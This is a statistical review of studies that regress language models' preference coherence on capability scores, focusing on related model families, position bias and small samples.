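# Few and related model families as data points in regressions of preference coherence on capability

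## What a coherence-versus-capability regression assumes about its data points

Preference coherence is the degree to which a language model's pairwise choices fit one consistent ranking. Models usually answer when asked which of two outcomes they prefer, so researchers can check whether thousands of these answers fit such a ranking. Several groups have done this for twenty or more models at a time and found that models with higher scores on a capability benchmark tended to be more coherent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) interprets this trend as a sign that value systems emerge in models as they grow. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend with newer models and different choices.

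The models in these plots come from a few developers. Many models were trained on overlapping data, and some started from the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of another model in the same plot. An ordinary regression nevertheless counts each model as a separate piece of evidence.

### How one model becomes one point

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Their prompt shows the model two outcomes, labelled Option A and Option B, and asks for only the letter of the preferred one. They present each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, because models have a position bias, which means they tend to pick the first or the second option regardless of its content. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

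Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues describe an algorithm that selects 8,965 of them, favouring pairs with similar estimated utilities and outcomes that have had few comparisons so far. At 20 answers per pair, one model gives 179,300 answers (this report's calculation).

To reduce the answers to a ranking, the researchers fit a Thurstonian utility model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assigns each outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next along a normal curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The utilities of two outcomes x and y vary independently of each other, so the difference between them also follows a normal curve, with mean μ_x − μ_y and variance σ²_x + σ²_y. The model prefers x whenever that difference is above zero, which happens with probability

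P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ²_x + σ²_y) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. With 500 outcomes there are 1,000 parameters to fit, a mean and a variance for each.

Utility model accuracy is the share of held-out pairwise choices that the fitted utilities predict correctly. Suppose a model usually picks a horse over a kayak and a kayak over $10, and the fitted utilities of the horse, kayak and $10 have means of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root in the formula is then 1. The predicted chance of choosing the horse over the kayak is Φ(0.6), or 73%, and the chance of choosing the kayak over $10 is the same. For the held-out pair, the predicted chance of choosing the horse over $10 is Φ(1.2), or 88%. This prediction is correct if the model mostly chooses the horse. If it mostly chooses the $10, the prediction is wrong,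 and no assignment of utilities could have matched all three choices.

Those three choices (horse over kayak, kayak over $10, and $10 over horse) would also form a cycle. Cycle probability is the chance that three randomly drawn options form a cycle, and computing it doesn't require a utility model. Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random in each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triplets and have a utility model accuracy close to 50%.

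Studies calculate cycle probability differently. Wang and colleagues divide the number of cyclic triplets by the number of triplets for which they have all three comparisons. Their 900 pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, fall into 20 separate sets of ten questions, which gives 2,400 triplets per model. Their 720 pairs of professional tasks give 1,680 (both totals are this report's own calculations). They count raw choices and randomise the order of the options, so position bias affects the score. A model that always answered "A" would look the same as one that chose at random. Mazeika and colleagues sample triplets at random, but the appendix they cite for the procedure contains no formula. Their simulated random chooser has a log cycle probability of −0.484, which is about 33% if the logarithm is to base 10, as on their graph. A plain count would give 25%, so cycle probabilities from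 the two studies are probably not on the same scale.

Each model's horizontal position is its capability score, which is measured separately from its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues use accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Wang and colleagues considered MMLU saturated for many of their models, so they used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. Their 20 models score from 12 to 57 on it. Each model contributes only two numbers to the regression, a capability score and a coherence score.

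### The line and its errors

Write x_i for the capability score of model i and y_i for its coherence score. The regression is

y_i = a + b·x_i + e_i

where a is the intercept, b the slope, and e_i the error, meaning the vertical distance between the model and the line. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The correlation r describes how tightly the points follow a line, from −1 to 1, and equals the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of x and divided by that of y. When coherence is measured by cycle probability, a negative r means that coherence rises.

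The usual standard errors and p-values require the errors to be independent across models. Learning that one model sits above the line must tell us nothing about whether another does. The test of a correlation shows what hangs on this. Its statistic is

t = r·√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and n is simply the number of points. Take an invented set of ten unrelated models with r = 0.5. The statistic is 1.63 and the p-value 0.14, which most researchers would call no evidence of a trend. Now enter every model a second time under a new name. The line is the same and r is still 0.5, but n is 20, the statistic rises to 2.45 and the p-value falls to 0.025. Nobody has learned anything new about language models in between.

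Models in the same family are not exact copies, but they tend to get the same questions wrong. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that, among 17 models that process images and text, per-question accuracy correlated at 0.67 on average between members of the same family and at 0.53 between families. These correlations measure agreement on single questions rather than distances from a regression line, so they do not carry over directly, but they make it odd to assume by default that the regression's errors are independent.

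The equation also assumes the same a and b for all models, whoever built them. Work on scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training, suggests that this assumption sometimes holds. *Sloth* (2024) compares formulas that give each family its own intercept with a formula that has one intercept for all, and finds that the shared intercept predicts well for some benchmarks. Slopes can also differ between families. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studies small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Their error falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes in each of five families, but at a different rate in each. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3, so a single slope would describe neither family well. After three doublings, the error is down to 44% of its starting value in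 the first family and 80% in the second (this text's own calculation).

### More answers do not make more models

With 179,300 answers per model it is tempting to think that the data are plentiful. They are plentiful for locating each point. The error e_i has two parts: the distance between the model's true coherence and the line, and the measurement error from having asked a limited number of questions. If the true distances have variance τ², and a single question contributes variance σ², then with k independent questions

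variance of e_i = τ² + σ²/k

and only the second term shrinks as k grows.

As an invented example, suppose true coherence scatters around the regression line with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each model's utility model accuracy is near 80%. Measuring that accuracy on 100 held-out pairs adds a measurement error of 4 points, which brings the total scatter to 6.4. With 1,000 pairs, the measurement error drops to 1.3 and the total to 5.2. With 10,000 pairs the total is 5.0, and more questioning cannot bring it below that. Doubling the number of unrelated models, spread over the same capability range, would cut the standard error of the slope by 29%. Mazeika and colleagues have already reached the point where more questioning adds little, since they found that going beyond 20 answers per pair had minimal impact on the fitted utilities.

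*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that repeating a prompt only samples again from the same distribution, so the result generalises safely only to that model. It adds that separate models are not independent either, because they learn from similar data, such as the web archive Common Crawl, or from text that older models wrote.

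Adding more "models" does not reliably solve the problem either. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) counts different random seeds, and even different checkpoints from one training run, as different models. This suits its purpose of predicting a large model's loss from models that take less compute to train. In a regression across developers, the same rule would let a researcher turn 20 data points into 200 by saving ten checkpoints of each model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a regression across many published models, reduces a milder form of this problem by keeping at most three models from any one paper, because models from the same paper may share similar innovations. The cap removes about 50 models and limits the weight of related models, but up to three from the same paper can still enter the regression.

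### What counts as one family

A model family is a set of models that share a developer, data and training recipe. Developers often don't disclose the data or the recipe, so the developer's name has to stand in for both. This definition is hard to apply to Llama, the series of models that Meta releases openly. The list of chat models in the study by Mazeika and colleagues includes nine Llama models, which could count as one family or as four (three models are from Llama 2, three from Llama 3.1, two from Llama 3.2 and one from Llama 3.3).

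Published papers use both broad and narrow senses of "family". *Predictable Scale* (2025) allows a broad sense, in which the models in a family share training methods, data pipelines or basic architecture, and all nine could qualify. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) uses only Llama 2, because mixing sub-versions would introduce differences in training data and protocol. The appendix of Mazeika and colleagues' study lists 33 models (the main text gives 23), and the number of families in that list depends heavily on the rule used. The counts below are this report's own calculations.

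| Rule for drawing families | Families among the 9 Llama models | Families among all 33 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 1 | 7 |
| Same main generation (Llama 2 apart from Llama 3.1–3.3) | 2 | 10 |
| Same version number | 4 | 12 |

Splitting families by version number can separate closely related models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models give in to pushback, notes that its Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters share a parent, so the differences between them understate what independent training runs might show. Mazeika and colleagues list Llama models of the same three sizes, with the two smaller ones labelled 3.2 and the 8-billion-parameter one labelled 3.1. If these are the same models, splitting by version puts three descendants of one parent in two families and treats those families as unrelated.

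Models could instead be grouped by their weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) counts two models as dependent when their weights belong to the same family tree, and tests for this using the weights themselves. The test can find relationships that developer names hide. For example, Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, turns out not to be independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. But two models that a developer trained separately on identical data would count as independent, even though they might have very similar preferences. The test also requires access to the weights, which rules out GPT, Claude and Gemini. Grouping by developer is a safer starting point for a plot that includes such models, and a trend that holds under only one of the rules in the table deserves suspicion.

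### Describing the tested models or predicting others

How much this matters depends on what the regression line is used for. It may only describe the models tested, as in "Among these 20 models, the more capable ones had fewer cycles." That statement requires no assumptions about how the models were selected, and it can be true even if some of them are related. Its only uncertainty is measurement error, which is small.

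The regression line may also be used to predict the coherence of models from untested families. The claim that "coherence rises with capability" is a prediction of this kind, as is any warning about future systems. Such predictions treat the tested families as a sample from a wider population, so they depend on the sampling argument. Researchers chose models that were well known and available rather than drawing them at random, and a second or third model from the same developer provides little evidence about how an unfamiliar developer's models will behave. For this purpose, the number of families matters more than the number of models. Both studies draw conclusions about language models in general, so the predictive claim is the one that needs defending.

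*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) uses a similar sample, 21 models from five families, to study a different question. It tests whether how similarly a model represents different languages correlates with its ability to transfer skills between them. The paper treats family membership as a confound because families differ in architecture and training data, and those differences alone could produce the correlation. Only one of the four measures compared kept its association with transfer under all the controls.

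A regression of coherence on capability can mislead in four ways. Developers whose models score higher on capability may also train them in ways that make their answers more consistent, which would bias the slope. This bias can reverse the slope, so that coherence rises with capability across all models but falls within every family. A single model at the edge of the capability range can shift the fitted line enough to determine the result. Finally, when models from the same family tend to fall on the same side of the line, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of models, so the usual confidence interval is too narrow.

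## The 2025 study that reported coherence rising with capability

Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.756 between utility model accuracy and MMLU accuracy. Cycle probability, which they plot on a logarithmic scale, fell as MMLU accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.787. Their claim that coherence rises with capability rests mainly on these two correlations. By this report's own calculation, a straight line in MMLU accuracy accounts for 57% (0.756²) of the variation in utility model accuracy between models. Who built the model may account for some of the other 43%.

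The researchers plotted several related measures against MMLU accuracy as well.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Utility model accuracy | 0.756 |
| Cycle probability (logarithm) | −0.787 |
| Average confidence | 0.873 |
| Expected-utility loss, odds stated | −0.874 |
| Expected-utility loss, odds left to the model | −0.676 |
| Instrumentality loss, realistic odds | −0.556 |
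| Instrumentality loss, unrealistic odds | 0.134 |
| Free-text answers that name the highest-utility option | 0.873 |

Average confidence is the share of the 20 answers that go to the more popular option, averaged over all pairs. Expected-utility loss measures how far a gamble's utility is from the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In expected utility theory, the two are equal. Suppose the fitted utilities of $100 and $0 are 1 and 0 (invented numbers). A 50–50 gamble between them should then have a utility of 0.5, so if the model's choices imply 0.8, the loss is 0.3. Other questions don't state the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should match a weighted average over the candidates who might win.

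Instrumentality loss comes from 20 small scenarios. In one of them, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and each choice leads with some probability to a promotion or to burnout. The loss is low if the utilities of the two choices follow from those of the two outcomes, given those probabilities. With unrealistic odds, where hard work made promotion less likely, the loss stayed high and no longer fell as MMLU accuracy rose. This control is useful because it suggests that capable models' rankings reflect which choices tend to lead to which outcomes. An arbitrary ranking would not reflect this, even if a model stuck to it consistently.

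However, the eight rows are not independent confirmations, because they use largely the same models and most of them depend on utilities fitted to the same kind of two-option question. If a model's answers are mostly noise, its utilities will be too, and its losses will be high regardless of how it values gambles. For a 50–50 gamble, utilities that were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 would give an average loss of 0.98 (this report's calculation).

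The utilities fitted to the researchers' simulated random chooser predicted 50.3% of held-out pairs, against 92.0% for GPT-4o. The random chooser's average confidence was 58.7%, against 90.3% for GPT-4o. Its confidence exceeds 50% because 20 random choices seldom split exactly ten and ten, and the expected figure is 58.8% (this report's own calculation). GPT-4o's log cycle probability of −1.61 corresponds to 2.5%. The paper reports probabilities below 1% for the largest models, so these must be models other than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models ranked. The comparison with the random chooser shows that GPT-4o does not answer at random, but it has no bearing on the slope because it involves only one real model.

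### Which models are in the plots

The main text mentions 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models without naming them. A separate figure names 21 models and shows that models' utilities become more alike as capability rises. The researchers used the 33 chat models in the appendix for "most experiments". The counts by developer are this report's own.

| Developer | Named in the similarity figure | Listed in the appendix |
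|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | 8 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 14 |
| Google (Gemma) | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 3 | 3 |
| Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 0 | 1 |
| xAI (Grok) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 33 |

The similarity figure contains 18 open models, all from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Besides the three OpenAI models, the appendix lists two other proprietary models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The 18 open and five proprietary models add up to 23, so they are very probably the models counted in the main text. The ten others in the appendix are Llama 2 70B, seven models from Alibaba's older Qwen1.5 series and two OLMo models.

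Neither the text nor the captions give the number of models in each scatter plot. The correlation of 0.756 could be based on 21, 23 or 33 models, and the number may differ between plots. For instance, in an analysis of how models value future money, the researchers excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a usable curve.

Meta and Alibaba supply most of the models on either list: 15 of the 23 (65%) or 23 of the 33 (70%). Anthropic and xAI have one model each, so their data can't show whether coherence rises with capability within either family. The three open families in the similarity figure each include both weak and fairly strong models, so a within-family comparison is at least possible for them.

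The evidence from inside the models comes from an even narrower sample. The researchers trained linear probes on each model's internal activity to predict the utilities they had fitted to its choices. Accuracy was near chance in the smallest model and rose with size. The figure showing this has three models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, all from Meta. Another figure adds Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, for a total of five models from two developers.

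There are also simpler explanations for the rise in probe accuracy. If a small model's choices are noisy, the utilities fitted to them are noisy too, and a probe will predict them poorly. The figure also reports each model's best layer, judged by test accuracy, and larger Llama models have more layers to choose from, which favours them, though probably only slightly.

### Intervals and robustness checks

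Mazeika and colleagues state in the required NeurIPS checklist that most of their major results use bootstrap confidence intervals. But they print no interval beside any of the correlations with MMLU accuracy, and they do not explain in the appendices how they computed the intervals.

A bootstrap resamples the data many times, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. Resampling each model's answers shows how precisely the study estimated that model's point. Resampling whole models shows how much the slope depends on which models the study included, but it treats eight Llama models as eight independent draws. The researchers don't specify in their checklist answer which of these they did.

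For a correlation of 0.756, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.90 if there are 21 models, and 0.56 to 0.87 if there are 33 (this report's own calculation). Both intervals are well above zero, but the formula assumes that the models are independent.

The paper contains no family fixed effect or other family term, and it reports no refit that leaves out a model or a family. Its robustness checks test whether a given model's utilities are stable. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the capitalisation and punctuation, reworded the prompt, replaced the labels "A" and "B", placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks, and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The utilities stayed much the same throughout.

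The published results of these checks cover GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which come from the same developer and rank first and sixth by MMLU accuracy among the 21 models. These results are good evidence that GPT-4o has stable utilities. The slope depends just as much on the weak models, but the paper reports no such checks for them. If a small Llama model were more consistent under different wording, for example, the line would be flatter.

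The paper's limitations section doesn't discuss relatedness either. The main limitation it describes is that different models may assume different starting points. For example, a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the news that it has. This makes utilities harder to compare between models, but it is less of a problem for coherence, which is measured within each model.

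### What "emerges with scale" can mean

Mazeika and colleagues write in their abstract that coherence "emerges with scale" and that value systems therefore emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". In the conclusion of the February 2025 version, they wrote of "genuine internal utilities", but they dropped the word "genuine" in the NeurIPS version.

The Center for AI Safety, where most of the paper's researchers work, extended the claim to future systems in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, writing that more advanced models may show even stronger goal-directed behaviour. A correlation among the 23 tested models is not enough to support this prediction about untested ones.

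"Scale" normally refers to the size of a model or of its training run, but the horizontal axis shows MMLU accuracy. The paper uses "scale", "capability" and "larger models" interchangeably. Size and MMLU accuracy are closely related among its open models. For the 18 in the similarity figure, the ranking by MMLU accuracy and the ranking by the parameter count in their names correlate at 0.89 (this report's own calculation). The largest mismatch is Llama 2 13B, which ranks fourth from the bottom on MMLU accuracy, below Llama 3.2 3B. The newer model has less than a quarter of the parameters but benefited from a later training recipe.

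Pairs like this could show whether coherence follows size or capability, but the sample contains very few, and most involve the two Llama 2 models. The comparison is impossible for the proprietary models because their developers don't publish parameter counts.

Models with high MMLU scores also tend to be better at following instructions. A small model may misread the preference question, mix up the options, or answer with something other than a letter. Its choices will then look incoherent even if it would rank the outcomes sensibly in another format. The paper does not report each model's rate of unusable answers, which would help to assess this. MMLU also uses lettered options, so a model that handles them badly can score low on both axes. This would produce an upward slope without any difference in the models' values.

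Position bias could have the same effect. Take two invented models with exactly the same perfect ranking of all 500 outcomes. The first lets the letter decide in 60% of pairs, scattered at random, and the second does so in 10%. Averaging over both orders turns each of those pairs into a 50–50 tie. If ties count as coin flips and the fitted utilities recover the true ranking, then

utility model accuracy = 1 − f

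cycle probability = f·(1 − f)

where f is half the share of pairs that the letter decides. The first model would have a utility model accuracy of 70% and a cycle probability of 21%. The second would have 95% and just under 5%. On a plot against MMLU accuracy this would look like a large gain in coherence, although both models rank the outcomes identically.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that position bias is stronger in smaller models. They argue that the bias is a strategy for expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. When GPT-4o has to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" whichever option is listed first. It consistently takes the money when the amount is $10,000 and the car when it is $1,000. They also found that averaging choices over both orders made utilities fit much better for many models.

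The better fit is weak evidence for this view. Averaging would improve the fit even if position bias were simply a defect, because a constant pull towards "A" helps each option equally often and cancels out. The car example is more convincing, since the bias appears exactly when the two options are close in value.

GPT-4o's cycle probability also fits the indifference account. If the 8% of held-out choices that its utilities fail to predict were scattered at random, the formula above would give a cycle probability of 7.4%, about three times the reported 2.5% (this report's own calculation). Switched choices cause fewer cycles when the two options are nearly equal in value, because a third option completes a cycle only if its value falls between theirs. Some of the 8% may be errors in the fitted utilities, so this is suggestive at best. All of this evidence also comes from a highly capable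 model. A 1-billion-parameter model that answers "A" to most questions may be indifferent, or it may not be processing the options.

In pairs where the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B". With only one model from each developer, this difference may be chance. But if a training recipe produces such biases, models from the same family will share them, and their errors in the regression will be correlated.

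Even if position bias always expresses indifference, that changes what the trend means. The increase in average confidence then means that more capable models are indifferent between fewer pairs, which the researchers call greater completeness. They concede that greater decisiveness alone does not show that preferences are coherent. Utility model accuracy is meant to settle that, but it also rises when ties become rarer, as the two invented models illustrate.

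### From consistent answers to utility maximisation

The paper's opening figure contrasts an "existing view" of AI with the researchers' finding that utility maximisation shapes AI outputs. Online critics objected that the experiments show only that models answer simple questions consistently. A utility maximiser must have consistent preferences and also act on them. People often say they prefer one thing and then choose another, and the critics saw no reason to assume that language models are different.

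Defenders of the paper pointed to the last row of the first table, which reports an experiment where the model answers an open question in its own words, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The researchers check whether it names the option with the highest fitted utility. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 36.6% of cases and the largest models in more than 60%. The answers contain no letters, so this result is also evidence against the whole trend being an artefact of lettered options. It doesn't rule that out, because the utilities still come from choices between "A" and "B", and noisy utilities would match the free answers less often.

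The critics replied that open questions still only elicit stated preferences. They wanted to see whether models working as agents, in varied settings where their actions have consequences, behave in line with the utilities from the multiple-choice questions. Mazeika and colleagues did not test this. Their results support the narrower claim that more capable models state preferences that are more consistent across questions and formats. Even that claim depends on a sample in which most of the models come from two developers.

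## Later studies with other models and other choices

Critics of the 2025 study objected that its models only stated preferences and never had to act on them. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues partly addressed this objection by making each model carry out the task it had chosen. They still found fewer cycles in more capable models. Other groups have measured preference coherence, with mixed results, but most tested ten models or fewer and did not fit a line against a capability score.

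### Choices that the models had to carry out

In the main coherence experiment, a model sees two questions, names the one it would rather answer, and then answers it. Of the 200 questions, 180 come from Quora and cover nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Wang and colleagues call the other 20 "leisure" questions. They created these by letting the models write essays on any topic, then having a language model invent questions that would prompt similar essays.

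A parallel experiment uses professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. The model starts work on the task it picked, and the researchers cut it off after 300 tokens (pieces of words) to save money. They don't tell the model about the cut-off before it chooses.

The 20 models come from ten developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supply four each, Google three, Meta and DeepSeek two each, and Alibaba, Mistral, xAI, Moonshot and MiniMax one each. This is a better spread than in the 2025 study, where Meta and Alibaba supplied about two thirds of the models.

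On the Quora questions, the logarithm of cycle probability had a correlation of −0.67 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.65. If the 20 models were independent, the standard formula would give the first correlation a 95% confidence interval from −0.86 to −0.32 (this report's own calculation). Preference strength, the average distance between a fitted choice probability and 50%, rose with the index, with correlations of 0.51 for Quora and 0.55 for GDPval.

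The fall in cycles and the rise in strength may be largely the same finding. Each model apparently answered each pair only once, whereas Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair. A single answer from a model with mild preferences will often go against its usual choice. If a hypothetical model has a perfectly consistent ranking but a fraction f of its answers go against it, the probability of a cycle is f·(1 − f), the same formula as for position bias. That is 21% if f is 30%, and 9% if f is 10%. A more decisive model would therefore have fewer cycles even if its ranking was no more consistent.

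The leisure questions also lower the cycle count. Nearly every model preferred them to all other categories, and each set of ten questions includes one, which appears in 36 of the set's 120 triplets. A model that always picked the leisure question and otherwise chose at random would have a cycle probability of 17.5% instead of 25% (this report's own calculation). Since almost all the models share this preference, it probably lowers the whole regression line without changing its slope much.

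### Position bias and reasoning

Wang and colleagues count cycles in raw choices, so position bias adds extra cycles. This bias was very strong in some models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favoured whichever professional task came first by odds of 257 to 1.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models that favored one position in at least about 76% of choices between equally attractive options. For Quora, this left 14 models, and the correlation weakened to −0.60 (p = 0.02) and the rank correlation to −0.43 (p = 0.13). For GDPval, it left 13 models, and the correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.42). They concede that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the GDPval trend. But 13 models are too few to rule out a trend. The 95% interval around −0.25 runs from −0.70 to 0.35, again assuming independent models (this report's own calculation).

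They nevertheless consider the unfiltered results more representative, arguing that choices that form a cycle are incoherent whether position bias or an inconsistent utility function produced them. This is reasonable if coherence only describes behaviour, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2025 study, whose researchers interpret position bias as a way of expressing indifference. On that interpretation, a model that answers "A" when it has no preference is coherent, but counting cycles makes it look less so. Both studies report the same trend, but their researchers disagree about whether this behaviour is coherent.

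The filter also mostly removes models that ran without reasoning, meaning that they answered without first working through the choice in writing. This was true of all six models that it excludes for Quora and six of the seven that it excludes for GDPval. On Quora, the average size of the position bias was 230 Elo points (a scale borrowed from chess ratings) for models without reasoning and 94 for the rest.

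Reasoning and capability are hard to separate in this sample. The nine models without reasoning have an average Intelligence Index of 26, and the other eleven average 42 (this report's calculation). If reasoning reduces position bias and position bias causes cycles, the line would slope downwards even without any further effect of capability. A regression with a term for reasoning could test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report one for coherence.

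### Other capability measures for the same models

The trend could depend on how Artificial Analysis combines its benchmarks. Wang and colleagues recomputed the correlations using six alternative measures, including scores from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Horizontal axis | Models | Quora cycles, r | GDPval cycles, r |
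|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena score | 20 | −0.70 | −0.48 |
| LMArena score, adjusted for style | 20 | −0.74 | −0.55 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| GPQA Diamond accuracy | 15 | −0.82 | −0.63 |
| Release date | 20 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 20 | −0.64 | −0.62 |

These figures make it unlikely that the trend is an artefact of one index. But they add no new evidence about models in general, because every comparison uses the same cycle probabilities from the same models. For example, if Anthropic's training makes all four Claude models unusually consistent, they will look unusually consistent in every comparison. The alternatives also closely track the Intelligence Index, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.97. The strongest correlations come from the two smallest samples, so they may reflect which models are missing.

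Release date predicts about as well as the Intelligence Index (−0.69 against −0.67). Newer models differ from older ones in training data and methods as well as in capability, and any of these could make choices more consistent. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim any of the measures causes the trends.

The researchers did test the influence of model families on a different result, tedium aversion, which is the tendency to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task is tedious than when it is creative. Tedium aversion rises with capability, and when they left out each family in turn, the weakest correlation was 0.49, without the Gemini models. They report no such test for coherence, so readers cannot tell whether the coherence trend also holds when any one family is left out.

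### When every model scores near the top

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the same kind of utility model as Mazeika and colleagues to study seven recent models. The options were policy proposals and lives saved in various religions, countries and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices very well for every model.

| Model | Mean utility model accuracy |
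|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 95.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.3% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.4% |

This is a ceiling effect, in which scores are all so close to the maximum that models can differ only slightly. The best and worst models differ by 2.2 percentage points. The easiest and hardest subjects differ by 6.5 points, from 98.6% for religions to 92.1% for policies, so the choice of options mattered about three times as much as the choice of model.

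Measurement error could account for a gap this small. Suppose each model's mean came from 400 held-out pairs (an invented number) and its true accuracy was 94%. The standard error would then be 1.2 points, larger than the 0.9-point standard deviation of the seven scores (both figures are this report's calculations). A line fitted through these points would be very weak evidence for or against a relationship with capability.

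A ceiling also makes the trend level off, which a straight regression line hides. If weak models score 60% and all strong ones about 95%, the line will slope upwards across the whole range even though coherence stopped rising somewhere in the middle. The seven models' results are consistent with such a plateau but cannot establish it, because Zhou and Ackerman tested no weak models on the same options.

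Their main experiment addresses the critics' question about action. They gave models writing tasks framed as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. Other models then judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of comparisons with texts written for one it ranked low (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Urging the model to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work. A model could therefore have high utility model accuracy without working harder for the outcomes it preferred. The experiment by Wang and colleagues is less demanding, since the model only has to do the task it named.

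### A null result on the 2025 study's own outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the 2025 study and asked whether models' preferences extend sensibly to better and worse versions of them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variants of each outcome, three with less of the quality that makes it attractive and three with more. Each outcome and its variants formed a seven-step ladder, and they kept 100 ladders after checks by people and GPT-5.5. Each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair.

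A model passes for a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. The share of passes ranged from 10.1% for a GLM model without chat training to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not appear to emerge from capability. Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 with reasoning 58.6%, although these two models are at opposite ends of the capability range in the study by Wang and colleagues. Within the GPT-5.4 series, the middle-sized model did best.

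This is the most direct challenge to the trend, but it has weaknesses. Ajayi and colleagues compare models without fitting a line against a capability score. Their 16 data points come from ten models by six developers, because they ran six models both with and without reasoning. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, also wrote the ladders.

A more serious problem with the pass rule is that a flat curve passes. A model that always picks the fixed statement, however good the alternative becomes, never violates the order. Ajayi and colleagues note that the curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat. They also report how often each model's choices showed a statistically significant trend across the seven steps. This share tended to be lower for models with higher pass rates, with a correlation of −0.54 across the 16 configurations (this report's own calculation). A high pass rate may therefore partly reflect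 insensitivity to differences between steps. If more capable models respond to smaller differences, they have more opportunities to fail.

Reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models, but by only 4.1 points in Opus 4.6 and 2.1 in Nemotron-3-Super. It lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate by 8.8 points. The finding that reasoning matters more than scale therefore depends mostly on three closely related models from one developer. It still somewhat supports the concern that reasoning explains part of the trend in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

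### Other measures of coherence

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested eight models on a number game in which the option worth the most points carries a penalty, such as deletion or reduced computing power. In one of the six versions, a less valuable option carries a reward instead. The severity ranges from 0 to 10, and it significantly affected the model's choices in 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario. The table shows the number of significant results for each model, counted for this report from the published p-values.

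| Developer | Significant scenarios out of six, by model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0, GPT-4o 6, GPT-5 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.0 Opus 1, Claude 4.1 Opus 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6 |

The oldest model in each family has fewer significant results than the newest, which suggests a trend with capability, but GPT-5 scores below GPT-4o. A count of significant results is also a poor measure of coherence. The prompt tells the model to maximise its points, and a model that always takes the most points, whatever the downside, follows a consistent ranking but scores zero. Mikaelson and colleagues found meaningful trade-offs in only five of the 48 combinations and interpret this as evidence against unified preferences, but the low number could equally mean that some models chose only by points.

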